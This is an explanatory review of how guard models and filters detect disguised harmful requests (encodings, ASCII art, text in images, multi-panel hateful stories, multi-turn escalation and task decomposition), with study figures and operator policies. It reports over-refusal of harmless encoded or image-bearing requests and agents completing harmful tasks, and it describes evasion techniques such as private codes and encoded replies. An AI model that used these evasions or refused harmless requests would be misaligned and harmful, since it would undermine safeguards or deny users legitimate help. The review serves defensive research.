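Retraining a small part of Llama Guard to recognise jailbreaks worked better than decoding, and blocked 91.67% of them without a decoder. Adding the decoders to the retrained guard raised this to 92.09%, although the paper's combined score for this version implies at least 93%. Either way, the decoders added little. The retrained guard may have learned what these attacks look like, in which case it could miss an unfamiliar disguise or block harmless text that resembles an attack. The researchers were also testing their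 own design.

Normalisation decodes known public encodings even when the guard can't, but it can't reverse an encoding rule that a user invents during the conversation. It also does nothing about paraphrase or metaphor. If two people agree that "watering the garden" means feeding the cat, there is nothing to decode because their messages are already in plain English.

Filters also often miss requests written in ASCII art, which forms letters out of punctuation marks. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, the median detection rate for these requests was 11.6%, the lowest of any technique. Of the 19 systems, 17 caught fewer than half of the requests, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

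### Harmless text that looks encoded

Programmers often paste Base64 into chat assistants. Email attachments, security certificates and login tokens all use it. A filter that flags any Base64 would flag all of these, but one that decodes the text first can handle many of them correctly. For example, an attached photograph decodes to bytes that aren't text, and an encoded settings file decodes to settings that the filter can read.

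A developer can train a guard on such cases. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard model for AI agents, pairs each type of risky encoded request with a harmless counterpart. For Base64, the counterpart is a request to decode "Hello World". For words with random characters inserted, it is a question about the delivery of order A7B3D. A normaliser could easily spoil that question by stripping the digits from the order number.

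Few studies measure false positives on encoded text. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined eleven papers on disguised attacks and two standard test sets for excessive refusal. Neither test set contained any encoded text.

The same researchers then tested four open chat assistants, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, on harmful and harmless requests written in look-alike letters. These were assistants rather than filters, but the measurement problem is the same. The figures are the shares of requests each assistant refused.

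| Assistant | Harmful, look-alike letters | Harmless, look-alike letters | Harmless, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 63% | 1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 93% | 48% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 30% | 11% |

Llama would rank first in a test of only harmful requests, but it refused harmless requests at exactly the same rate, so its refusals did not indicate whether a request was harmful. Qwen tied for last on the harmful requests but was the best of the four at telling the two kinds apart. In two of the assistants, the loss of this ability came mainly from the prompt's statement that the text was encoded, and less from the unusual letters.

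### Counting characters per token

In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) of the software company JFrog propose a filter that detects encoded text without decoding it. The filter uses a side effect of tokenisation, the step that splits text into tokens before a language model processes it.

Most tokenisers get their vocabulary from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large collection of text. After many joins, common words have their own tokens. The four tokenisers in the study have vocabularies of roughly 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. An encoded word rarely occurs in the collection often enough to get its own token. For example, "that" becomes "wkdw" when every letter moves three places along the alphabet, and a tokeniser generally has to represent such a string with several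 shorter tokens.

The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. The paper's example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser turns it into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Shifting each letter three places in the alphabet leaves the length unchanged but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokeniser is 2.92, so the filter passes the original and flags the shifted version. The calculation adds almost no computation, because the model has to tokenise the prompt anyway.

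To set and test the thresholds, Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public sources. They encoded each one in five ways: Base64, binary digits, a three-place letter shift, reversed text and digits in place of letters. They did not test ROT13, which is also a letter shift and probably breaks into similarly short tokens. The best thresholds were between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser. Overall accuracy was 99.7% to 99.9%.

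The paper gives no separate false-positive rate, but its results allow an estimate. With each tokeniser, the filter has exactly the same accuracy on four of the five encodings. Different encodings are unlikely to produce the same number of misses, so the errors must come almost entirely from the ordinary prompts, which every comparison shares. If so, the filter missed almost nothing except some reversed text. It wrongly flagged about 0.4% of ordinary prompts with Llama 3.2's tokeniser, 0.8% with those of GPT-4o and Qwen 3, and 1.2% with Gemma 3's.

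A service with a 0.8% false-positive rate would flag 8,000 out of a million ordinary messages. The real rate could well be higher, since the researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Their prompts were also in English. Even unencoded Chinese and Arabic text has few characters per token, so the researchers had to add a second, older tokeniser to recognise those scripts, and they left encoded Chinese and Arabic out of the study.

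A short encoded passage can also go undetected in a long ordinary message, because the ordinary text raises the average. The researchers propose calculating the ratio over a sliding window of, for instance, five tokens. This works on strings as short as about three tokens, but each extra window adds another chance of wrongly flagging a product code or a surname. The researchers illustrate the sliding window with an example but report no error rate for it.

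The filter can't assess what text means, so it flags a birthday greeting in Base64 as readily as a threat. It also passes any private code made of ordinary words, because their tokens are ordinary too. The filter takes little compute, which makes it useful for finding text to send to a decoder, but its flags are a poor reason to block anyone.

### Passing, blocking or sending on

Some text will remain unreadable however good the normaliser is. It may be encrypted, in an unknown code, or from a damaged file. An operator can let it through to the model, block it, or send it to a more capable model to check.

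Suppose, as an invented example, that 5,000 messages in a million contain text the filter can't read, and that 10 of these are harmful. For the second opinion, the table uses the rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in tests by Waibl and colleagues, where it caught 86.4% of jailbreaks of many kinds and wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts written in the same styles.

| Policy | Harmful messages that reach the model | Harmless messages blocked | Extra calls to a large model |
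|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 4,990 | 0 |
| Send to a stronger model | about 1 | about 620 | 5,000 |

Passing encoded text that the filter can't read still leaves some protection, because the model may be unable to decode the text or may refuse the request, and an output filter can still check the reply. But this policy protects least when the model is far more capable than its filter, which is also when the answer would be most useful to an attacker.

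Blocking encoded text suits a narrow service, such as the virtual assistant for customers of Transurban, the toll-road operator that worked on DecipherGuard. Few of those customers need to write in Base64. The same rule would make little sense for a programming assistant, whose users may need help with encoded text.

The third policy adds a wait, since nearly all the general models that Waibl and colleagues tested took more than half a second per prompt, but in this example it delays only one message in 200. Stronger models can also make use of encoded text that small guards miss. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested whether general models could find indicators of compromise (traces of an attack) in program code. All of them found the traces in plain text, and most still performed well when they were in Base64.

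A stronger model doesn't guarantee detection either. In Waibl and colleagues' tests on ASCII art, the general models had a median detection rate of only 10.1%, against 43.1% for the specialised systems. Human reviewers also need the text decoded. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that Base64 and ROT13 can hide harmful text from them as well as from guardrails.

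For most general-purpose assistants, the third policy looks best if a normaliser has first undone the encodings it can. Its main drawback is the 620 blocked users. An operator could block fewer by asking the stronger model to write out the decoded text and then judging that text, which would no longer look suspicious merely for being encoded.

### Amazon's three layers

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells a filtering service called Bedrock Guardrails to businesses that build on language models. AWS's own account of the service's defences, *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, gives no detection or false-positive rates.

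AWS deliberately does not try to decode everything that users send. Its basic layer lets encoded text through to the model, then filters the reply for harmful content, sensitive information and topics that the customer has forbidden. According to AWS, undoing every combination of encodings in real time would take too much computing, because people can nest them (for example, ROT13 inside hexadecimal inside Base64) or mix encoded passages with ordinary sentences. AWS also says that trying to do so would raise false alarms on product codes, technical documents and program code.

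The argument is sound for nested and unusual encodings but weaker for plain Base64, which a computer can decode in a tiny fraction of a second. Checking the reply helps only if the reply is readable, and in the 2023 experiments by Wei and colleagues, Base64 requests worked best when the reply was also in Base64.

AWS's second layer, a filter for prompt attacks, is meant for that case. It checks for requests that the model encode its answers and blocks them before the model replies. This works only if the filter recognises the request, so it has the same difficulty with disguised wording as any other input filter.

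Customers who want stricter rules can add a third layer by declaring encoded text a forbidden topic in prompts, replies or both. AWS gives two examples, one covering encodings in general and the other only Morse code. It recommends this layer for high-security settings and advises customers to test it on legitimate text that looks encoded. So this layer blocks unreadable text that the basic layer would let through. None of the three layers sends the text to a stronger model.

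### Replies in a public encoding or a private code

An output filter that reads only the reply can usually handle Base64, because it can recognise the encoding's alphabet and decode the text without the prompt. It can decode four characters at a time, so it doesn't have to wait for the end of the reply. ROT13 is just as easy to decode, one letter at a time, once the filter has recognised it.

Short encoded replies are harder to catch. AWS gives the example of a company that has forbidden its assistant to discuss Amazon's shares. A user writes "amazon" in Base64 and asks for the stock symbol in the same form, and the model returns "QU1aTg", which decodes to "AMZN". The reply is only six characters long and lacks the equals signs that would normally end it. A normaliser that ignored strings shorter than twelve characters would miss it, while one that checked every six-character string would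 waste a lot of computation on ordinary words.

An output filter cannot decode a private code if the key is only in the prompt. Suppose a user tells the model that Oslo means flour, Lima means butter and Cairo means sugar, and then asks for a shortbread recipe in those terms. The reply might read "Start with three days in Oslo, then two in Lima and one in Cairo." The filter would find nothing to flag, because the spelling and token lengths are normal and the sentence makes sense as travel advice. An exchange classifier would have the key, but it would still have to work out that the itinerary was a recipe.

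## Text inside images

A normaliser can decode Base64 because it receives the encoded characters, but a photograph of a handwritten note contains only pixels. If a user photographs the question "How do I descale a kettle?" and types "Please answer the question in the picture", a text filter receives only the typed sentence. It would have nothing to flag even if the note asked something harmful.

The assistant receives the picture as well. Its vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images, cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into numbers that the model can handle alongside words. The model can then answer the note as if the user had typed it. This produces no transcript of the note, so an operator who wants to filter its words has to make one.

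### The same request typed and pictured

When a request written in an image gets past the input filter, the model may still refuse it. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters refused harmful requests. They gave the models 472 requests, first as typed text and then as pictures of text in plain, handwritten and poster-style lettering. Each picture came with the same neutral sentence, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. GPT-4o judged which replies were refusals.

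| Model | Refused when typed | Refused when pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 92.3% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Average of all ten | 92.6% | 87.5% |

The gap between refusal rates for typed and pictured requests is smaller in newer models. Among Qwen models of similar size, it shrank from 12 percentage points to 2 and then disappeared. Size also matters. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's refusal rate was 13 percentage points lower for pictured requests than for typed ones, while the 32-billion-parameter version refused almost the same share of both. The improvement isn't uniform, though, as a version of Qwen3.5 that reasons before it answers still refused 98.5% of the typed requests and 93.9% of the pictured ones.

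Gemma 4 refused more often when the request was in a picture, but this may have little to do with reading the picture. When Li and colleagues attached a blank image to the typed requests, Gemma's refusals rose from 94.5% to 98.2%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that a blank image also makes some models refuse more harmless requests. Of 100 questions that sound harmful but aren't, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12 without an image and 63 with a blank one. Two of the other three commercial models they tested showed the same effect, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The blank image had almost no effect on plainly neutral requests for three of the four models.

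A fair comparison of typed and pictured requests therefore needs a blank image attached to the typed ones. Without it, a model that has become more likely to refuse any request with an image appears to be better at reading images. The extra refusals do prevent some harmful answers, since the blank image lowered the attack success rate by 5 to 18 points, but they also affect people who attach a photograph to a sensitive question.

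Li and colleagues also found 48 to 130 neurons (single numerical features) in each model that drive refusals of harmful text. Disabling these neurons lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points on requests similar to those used to find them. When they repeated the search with harmful pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect.

Models refused less often when the picture showed a harmful activity without naming it. InternVL3.5 8B refused 57.8% of those requests, compared with 89.2% when the picture contained the words. Much of the protection against harmful requests in pictures therefore seems to come from the model reading the words and reacting to them as text.

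### Extracting the text first

The most direct remedy is to extract the text from the image with optical character recognition (OCR) software and run the existing text filter on it. The operator adds the extracted text to the typed prompt before filtering, because a question such as "How do I do this?" and the words on a pictured note may be harmful only together.

*KidsNanny* (2026) describes a moderation system for children. An image classifier and an object detector first screen the image in 11.7 milliseconds. OCR then extracts any text, and a 7-billion-parameter language model reads that text and a list of the detected objects, but doesn't receive the image. The whole process takes 120 milliseconds, a short delay in a chat.

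Even with perfect OCR, the filter would do only about as well as on typed requests. Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 of 100 harmful requests in plain text. If the same requests were sent as pictures and OCR garbled one in ten beyond recognition, it would block only about 88.

Extracting text from images could increase false alarms, because people often photograph writing that isn't a request. A teenager might attach a screenshot of a threat and ask what to do about it, and a filter that judged the extracted words without her question would flag her message. Models can also refuse harmless questions because of the attached image. When Li and colleagues paired pictures of harmful requests with unrelated, harmless questions, the ten models they tested refused between 10.6% and 59.9% of the time.

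### Guard models that read images

A guard model with its own vision encoder can judge the picture and the typed words together, without a transcript of the text in the picture. Meta released one, Llama Guard 3 Vision, in November 2024 (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024). It has 11 billion parameters and works like the earlier Llama Guard models, with a picture added to the conversation. On Meta's internal test set, it caught 62.3% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless ones. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same job, caught 84.3% but flagged 48.5% of the harmless prompts, partly because the researchers counted a prompt as flagged "unsafe" when GPT-4o refused to classify it.

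Chi and colleagues say the detection rate is low because prompts with pictures can be ambiguous. If someone sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the guard can't always identify which object they mean.

Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on only one image per prompt. Its 2025 successor accepts several, has 12 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor, according to the model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*. Running it takes far more computation than OCR, although an OCR pipeline also has to run a text filter.

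Guards from other developers have since outperformed Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama Guard 4. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared guards on five sets of prompts with images. Llama Guard 3 Vision had an average F1 score of 25.2%, Llama Guard 4 scored 42.3% and the 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL scored 78.0%. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter guard scored highest, at 80.6%.

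Two of the five sets appear to test whether an image is harmful in itself, which the Llama Guard models were not built to judge. Without these two sets, the two Llama Guards' averages rise to about 42% and 56%, but GuardReasoner-VL still reaches 87%. The researchers gave their own guard an advantage by setting its threshold separately for each test where they could, so its lead of less than three points over GuardReasoner-VL is weak evidence that it is better.

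F1 doesn't show how many harmless prompts a guard flags. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this separately for 15 general and specialised models used as guards. The table gives results for four of these models and the average. The "trick wording" column covers harmless pictures paired with stock phrases from known jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown.

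| Guard | Harmful text in pictures, caught | Ordinary picture questions, flagged | Harmless pictures with trick wording, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 (general) | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| OmniGuard 7B | 77% | 3% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 95% | 21% | 74% |
| MultiGuard | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Average of all 15 | 78% | 17% | 46% |

MultiGuard flagged most of the harmless pictures with trick wording, despite its perfect scores in the first two columns. It also flagged 79% of prompts whose pictures the researchers had replaced with a blank image, so it was evidently reacting to the typed phrase. An attacker who phrased the request differently might get past it, and an ordinary user who used the same phrase would be blocked. OmniGuard rarely flagged harmless pictures, but it missed almost a quarter of the harmful text.

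### Judging the reply

The third remedy is to filter the model's reply, which is ordinary text even when the question is in an image. An operator can use an existing output filter without OCR or a second vision encoder. However, the filter can't stop a harmful answer until the model has written at least part of it.

A text filter should do about as well on replies to questions in images as on replies to typed questions, except when a reply makes sense only with the picture. For example, "Use the two bottles on the left" is harmless or dangerous depending on what is in the bottles.

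An exchange classifier judges a reply together with its prompt, and some can include images in that check. Llama Guard 3 Vision has a mode that reads the image, the prompt and the reply. In Meta's tests, this mode caught 91.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. The guard did much worse at classifying prompts.

Checking replies was also more robust against attackers who control the picture, since they have much less control over what the model writes. Chi and colleagues slightly altered the pixels of the pictures in 100 harmful conversations, using full knowledge of the guard's parameters to mislead it. The share of harmful prompts that the guard classified as safe rose from 21% to 70%, while the share for harmful replies rose only from 6% to 22%.

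The 91.6% figure probably won't hold on other tests. NVIDIA's catalogue page for Llama Guard 4 reproduces the results of a later internal test at Meta. When the conversation contained one image, Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. The page lists the 41% as 10 points above Llama Guard 3 Vision, so the older guard must have caught about 31%, compared with 91.6% on Meta's earlier internal test. *SafeAtlas-VL*, by Wang and colleagues, reports results closer to the lower figure, with an average F1 on replies of 37.3% for Llama Guard 3 Vision and 51.9% for Llama Guard 4.

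Chi and colleagues recommend checking both prompts and replies. An operator who can check only one should probably check replies, because that works even if no filter can read the picture. Adding OCR is still useful for an operator who already has a good text filter.

### When the filter and the model read different text

OCR and image guards fail if the model can read something in the picture that they can't. This can happen when a guard processes the image at a lower resolution than the model does. KidsNanny runs OCR on the image at its original size, while Llama Guard 3 Vision rescales it into four squares of 560 by 560 pixels. Scaling a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 shrinks letters 20 pixels high to about 5 pixels. A guard working at the smaller size may be unable to read text that a model can read at a larger size.

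Layout can also cause a mismatch. Suppose a note has two columns:

```
Water         Feed
the roses     the cat
```

An image might show a note with "Water the roses" in one column and "Feed the cat" in the next, each with a line break after the first word. OCR software that reads straight across returns "Water Feed the roses the cat". It gets the words right but puts them in the wrong order, and a text filter could miss a harmful instruction scrambled in the same way.

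Unusual image proportions also cause problems. *Text2VLM* (2025), which describes a tool for turning typed test prompts into images, reports that long phrases can produce images of unusual shape, which open models stretch or crop before reading. Handwriting and scripts that the OCR software doesn't support are other obvious gaps. MITRE's catalogue also lists very small text, text in the same colour as its background, and text in a file's metadata, which isn't visible in the image.

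*Omni-UBench* includes a test set of pictures of text that is also disguised, for example by replacing words or encoding them. Average detection fell from 78% on plain pictured text to 43% on this set. OmniGuard 7B fell from 77% to 9%, but MiMo-V2.5, which is more than forty times its size, caught 95% of the disguised examples. As with Base64, the small guards probably could not read disguised text that a large model can read easily.

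An operator can reduce the mismatch by giving the filter the same resized image that the model receives, and by sending pictures to a stronger model when OCR confidence is low. Another approach does without a separate system for reading the image. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that works from a multimodal model's internal representations, after the model has combined the picture with the typed words. If that model is also the assistant, the guard uses the assistant's own reading of the image. In a comparison run by its developers, PGuard with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reached an average F1 of 0.741 on prompts with images, against 0.474 for Llama Guard 4.

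### Harm in the combination of picture and words

Correctly reading the text in an image doesn't help a filter when the words and the picture are harmful only in combination. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which becomes an insult over a picture of a skunk. OCR would extract the caption correctly, and a text filter would rightly find it harmless.

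*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) describes a dataset of more than 10,000 memes that Facebook's AI researchers built around this problem. Three people rated each meme as definitely hateful, definitely not hateful or unclear. For memes rated hateful, the researchers then looked for the smallest change that made them harmless, replacing either the picture or the caption. For example, they could replace the picture in the skunk meme with a bunch of roses, or the caption with "a skunk crossing a lawn".

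These counterparts make it hard for a detector to do well by reading only the text or only the image. A detector that reads only captions classifies the skunk and roses memes the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that 40% of the memes in the evaluation sets were hateful through the combination of text and image, and another 40% were harmless counterparts. Another 10% were hateful in one part alone, nearly always the text, and the rest were unrelated harmless memes.

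Half the memes were hateful, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) reports that the best early models were right 64.73% of the time, compared with about 85% for people.

Models could also take a shortcut on this dataset. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) points out that most of the hateful memes were made harmless by replacing the caption with a description of the picture. A model could therefore learn that descriptive captions are safe without understanding how a caption and a picture combine. For the final round of the accompanying competition, the organisers added harmless counterparts that VisualBERT, a standard model at the time, had misclassified.

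Later models still miss many such combinations. *Omni-UBench* includes a newer set, SIUO, in which harmless text and a harmless picture are unsafe together. The 15 models caught 39% of these cases on average, half their rate on plain pictured text. OmniGuard 7B, which had so few false alarms, caught 8%. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B did best with 73%, but some of that may come from flagging too much in general, since it also flagged 21% of ordinary picture questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash is better evidence of progress because it caught 71% and flagged only 2% of the ordinary questions, although it flagged 37% of the harmless pictures with trick wording.

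### Hateful stories told in harmless pictures

A hateful message can also be spread over several pictures. A Nazi children's book from 1936 shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer, and then the same couple in poverty beside the lawyer, now fat and rich. Each picture is an ordinary scene, but together they imply that the lawyer ruined his clients. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) reproduce these pictures and ask whether current image generators will draw new stories of this kind.

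The researchers collected 4,151 posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, over two weeks in March 2026. Two annotators picked out posts that told a story in at least two steps and targeted a group of people. The researchers excluded nine stories for legal and ethical reasons, which left 55. They rewrote each story as two to five image prompts that describe ordinary scenes, in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, for a total of 330 versions.

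Five image generators from Google and OpenAI attempted every version three times. They left only 2.2% to 6.2% of the stories unfinished. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the finished stories to be hateful, depending on the generator.

The two generators with the lowest rates scored low because they garbled Chinese writing inside the pictures, not because they were safer. The garbling destroyed the message of stories that relied on a sign or speech bubble. In English, both produced hateful stories at least 96.9% of the time. Small models similarly resisted Base64 requests because they couldn't read them.

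Leng and colleagues tested detectors on 969 hateful picture stories from three of the generators and 990 harmless ones. As in the Hateful Memes dataset, each harmless story is a small variation on a hateful one, with the same setting and similar characters. For detectors that accept only one image, the researchers joined each story's panels into a single tall picture.

| Detector | Input | Hateful stories caught | Harmless stories flagged |
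|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Separate panels | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Separate panels | 48.9% | 0.6% |
| Q16 | Joined panels | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | Joined panels | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate panels | 1.4% | 0% |
| LlavaGuard | Joined panels | 0% | 0% |

The specialised safety tools did worst, even though they received every panel. The general models were much better at connecting the panels, but the best of them still missed a third of the stories.

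Leng and colleagues improved on this by having Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describe the whole story in words before judging it. On joined panels, this raised the share of harmful stories it caught from 66.7% to 80.2% and lowered false positives from 3.1% to 0.3%. Like OCR, the method turns pictures into text, but the description also covers who appears and what changes from one panel to the next.

The researchers also retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets, which raised its detection rate from 25.9% to 78.9% and its false positive rate from 0.4% to 5.9%. Some test stories were new versions of training stories, but the model still detected 76.7% of the entirely new ones.

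The company that runs the generator can intervene earlier because it has the user's prompts. Leng and colleagues placed a conversation-level detector in front of the generator, again using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Before each new picture, it reads all the prompts so far and ends the session if they add up to a hateful story. It caught 97.3% of the hateful stories and wrongly stopped 1.82% of the harmless ones. When the user supplied the first picture, the detector read that too, and it caught 92.6% of the hateful stories and stopped none of the 990 harmless ones.

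Reading the prompts probably works better because they state in words what a detector would otherwise have to work out from the drawings. Rereading the earlier prompts at each check takes more computation than checking each prompt alone. For a five-panel story, the detector makes five checks and reads 15 prompts in total.

The 1.82% false-positive rate comes from 2 stories out of 110, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%. At 1.82%, if one session in a thousand were hateful, about 95% of the detector's interventions would be wrong. Ordinary comics should cause fewer false alarms than these near-copies of hateful stories, but the study did not measure how many.

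The detection rate may also be lower in practice. Leng and colleagues wrote the stories so that each prompt would look harmless alone, but they did not try to deceive a detector that reads all the prompts together. A user could also request the panels in separate sessions and put them in order afterwards. A social network that receives the finished comic has no prompts to check, so it has to judge the pictures, which is the weaker method.

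## Harmful intent spread over several turns

A user can spread a request over several messages, whereas an encoded or photographed request arrives complete in one. There are two ways to spread a request out, and they require different detectors.

In gradual escalation, the conversation starts on a harmless topic and each request goes a little further than the last, until the requests are openly harmful. By then the model has already complied with several similar requests, which can make it more likely to comply with the next. A filter that reads one message at a time may catch the later requests, although a message such as "Now explain the second part in more detail" means little without the ones before it.

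In task decomposition, the user divides a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Suppose someone asks an office assistant when a colleague usually finishes work, then which station she walks to, and later which evenings her flatmate is away. A friend could have a good reason to ask any of these questions, but together the answers would help a stranger follow her home. A filter can detect the harm only if it considers the questions together.

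### Guard models and divided tasks

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guard models detect harm that emerges only over several steps. Its collection, released in April 2026, contains 2,653 harmful tasks for computer-use agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files.

Each task looks like ordinary technical work. The agent might have to find out why a program fails its tests and fill the gaps in a file, but the tests pass only if it adds harmful content, such as code that copies private data to an outsider. The tasks cover ten kinds of harm and ten methods of introducing it. Some of these methods go beyond decomposition, such as falsely claiming that the work is a security audit or encoding instructions in Base64.

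The researchers gave four guard models the text of each task in stages, starting with the first step alone, then the first two steps joined, and so on up to the full sequence. The guards read only this text, not what an agent did in response. The table shows the share of tasks that each guard labelled unsafe.

| Text the guard read | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen3Guard 8B |
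|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 4.11% | 2.30% | 1.36% | 0.87% |
| First two steps | 11.61% | 5.28% | 3.58% | 3.51% |
| First three steps | 22.04% | 11.46% | 9.52% | 10.32% |
| First four steps (longer tasks only) | 34.95% | 22.92% | 21.37% | 22.22% |
| Full sequence | 27.03% | 16.59% | 15.30% | 16.21% |

No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks on the first step. Giving the guards all the instructions together greatly improved detection, but even the best guard missed nearly three quarters of the harmful tasks.

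The rates for four steps are higher than those for the full sequence because they cover only the 1,296 tasks with four or more steps, while the other rows cover all 2,653. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 453 of the longer tasks after four steps and about 717 of all tasks at the end. If its verdicts on the longer tasks changed little after the fourth step, it flagged only about 19% of the shorter ones. The guard therefore probably didn't get worse after the fourth step. Longer tasks are easier to recognise, perhaps because they contain more text that can look wrong.

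The guards received only harmful tasks, so the results include no false-positive rate. Some of the increase in flagging as the steps are joined could come from a tendency to flag any long list of technical instructions.

The three versions of Qwen3Guard did almost equally well on full sequences, although the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Feng and colleagues infer that the problem is the guards' training data, not their size. That seems right for guards of this kind, but the largest version has only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison can't rule out that a far larger model would do better.

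The agents didn't reliably refuse the tasks either. Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the record of each agent's actions, put the attack success rate at between 20% and 90%. The software around the model made a large difference. Kimi K2, an open model, did harm in 25% of the tasks when it ran in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), 71% in the open-source OpenClaw and 90% in IFlow. But its successor, Kimi K2.5, did harm more often in Claude Code (78%) than in OpenClaw (50%), so neither tool is safer for every model.

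Harm also increased as the agents worked. With a version of Qwen2.5 in IFlow, the judge rated 23% of the runs harmful after the first step and 68% after the third. The paper gives two overall rates for this pairing, 64% and 75%, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. A check on the first step alone would still have missed most of the harm.

### Adding up scores across turns

The simplest conversation-level detector adds up the scores that an ordinary filter gives to single turns. Let s(t) be the score of turn t, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, and let R(t) be a running score for the conversation, which starts at zero:

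R(t) = 0.8 × R(t − 1) + s(t)

The running score is the current turn's score plus four fifths of the previous running score, so older turns count for progressively less. In an invented example, one conversation escalates slowly over four turns. Another is a harmless chat about medicines, which scores 0.2 on every turn because the subject is slightly sensitive. The operator flags any single turn above 0.5 and any running score above 0.8.

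| Turn | Escalating: turn score | Escalating: running score | Harmless: turn score | Harmless: running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| 5 | | | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | | | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 7 | | | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 8 | | | 0.2 | 0.83 |

No turn in the escalating conversation reaches 0.5, so a filter that judges single turns never flags it. The running score passes 0.8 at the fourth turn. But the harmless chat also passes 0.8, at the eighth turn, although nothing about it has changed since the first. When the turn score stays constant, the running score approaches five times that value, so the detector eventually flags any chat whose turn scores stay above 0.16.

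Raising the threshold to 1 would keep the harmless chat from ever being flagged, because its running score approaches 1 without reaching it. But the detector would then miss the escalating conversation at turn four. Letting old scores fade faster works better in this example. With a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the escalating conversation reaches 0.65 and the harmless chat stays below 0.4, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them. However, the shorter memory would cause the detector to miss an attack that unfolds slowly.

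No choice of factor or threshold helps if the scores for individual turns carry no information. The guards in the AgentHazard tests labelled more than 95% of first steps safe, and a running total of zero scores stays at zero. A running score can therefore catch escalation, but a detector has to read the steps together and work out their purpose to catch a divided task.

### Following a conversation with a small network

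In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tried to catch both patterns. They use the term "conversational risk accumulation" for cases where a conversation breaks the operator's policy even though every turn, judged alone, stays below the filter's threshold.

Their detector computes three signals at each turn. The first measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic. The second counts the facts the assistant has revealed about each person or organisation, weighted by how sensitive they are. The third tracks whether the assistant refuses less often as the conversation goes on.

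To test the detector, the researchers generated 1,200 conversations with eight user turns each. Half are harmful when the turns are taken together, and the other half are harmless conversations on matching topics. In each harmful conversation, the user either splits a task into fragments, wears down the assistant's refusals, or collects personal facts one at a time.

A weighted sum of the three signals barely distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.598. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful conversation gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, the weighted sum flagged two thirds of the harmless ones.

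The detector failed partly because the software that looks for names recognised famous names more often than invented ones. The harmful conversations about personal facts involved invented people, while their harmless counterparts were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, so the detector rated the harmless conversations as riskier.

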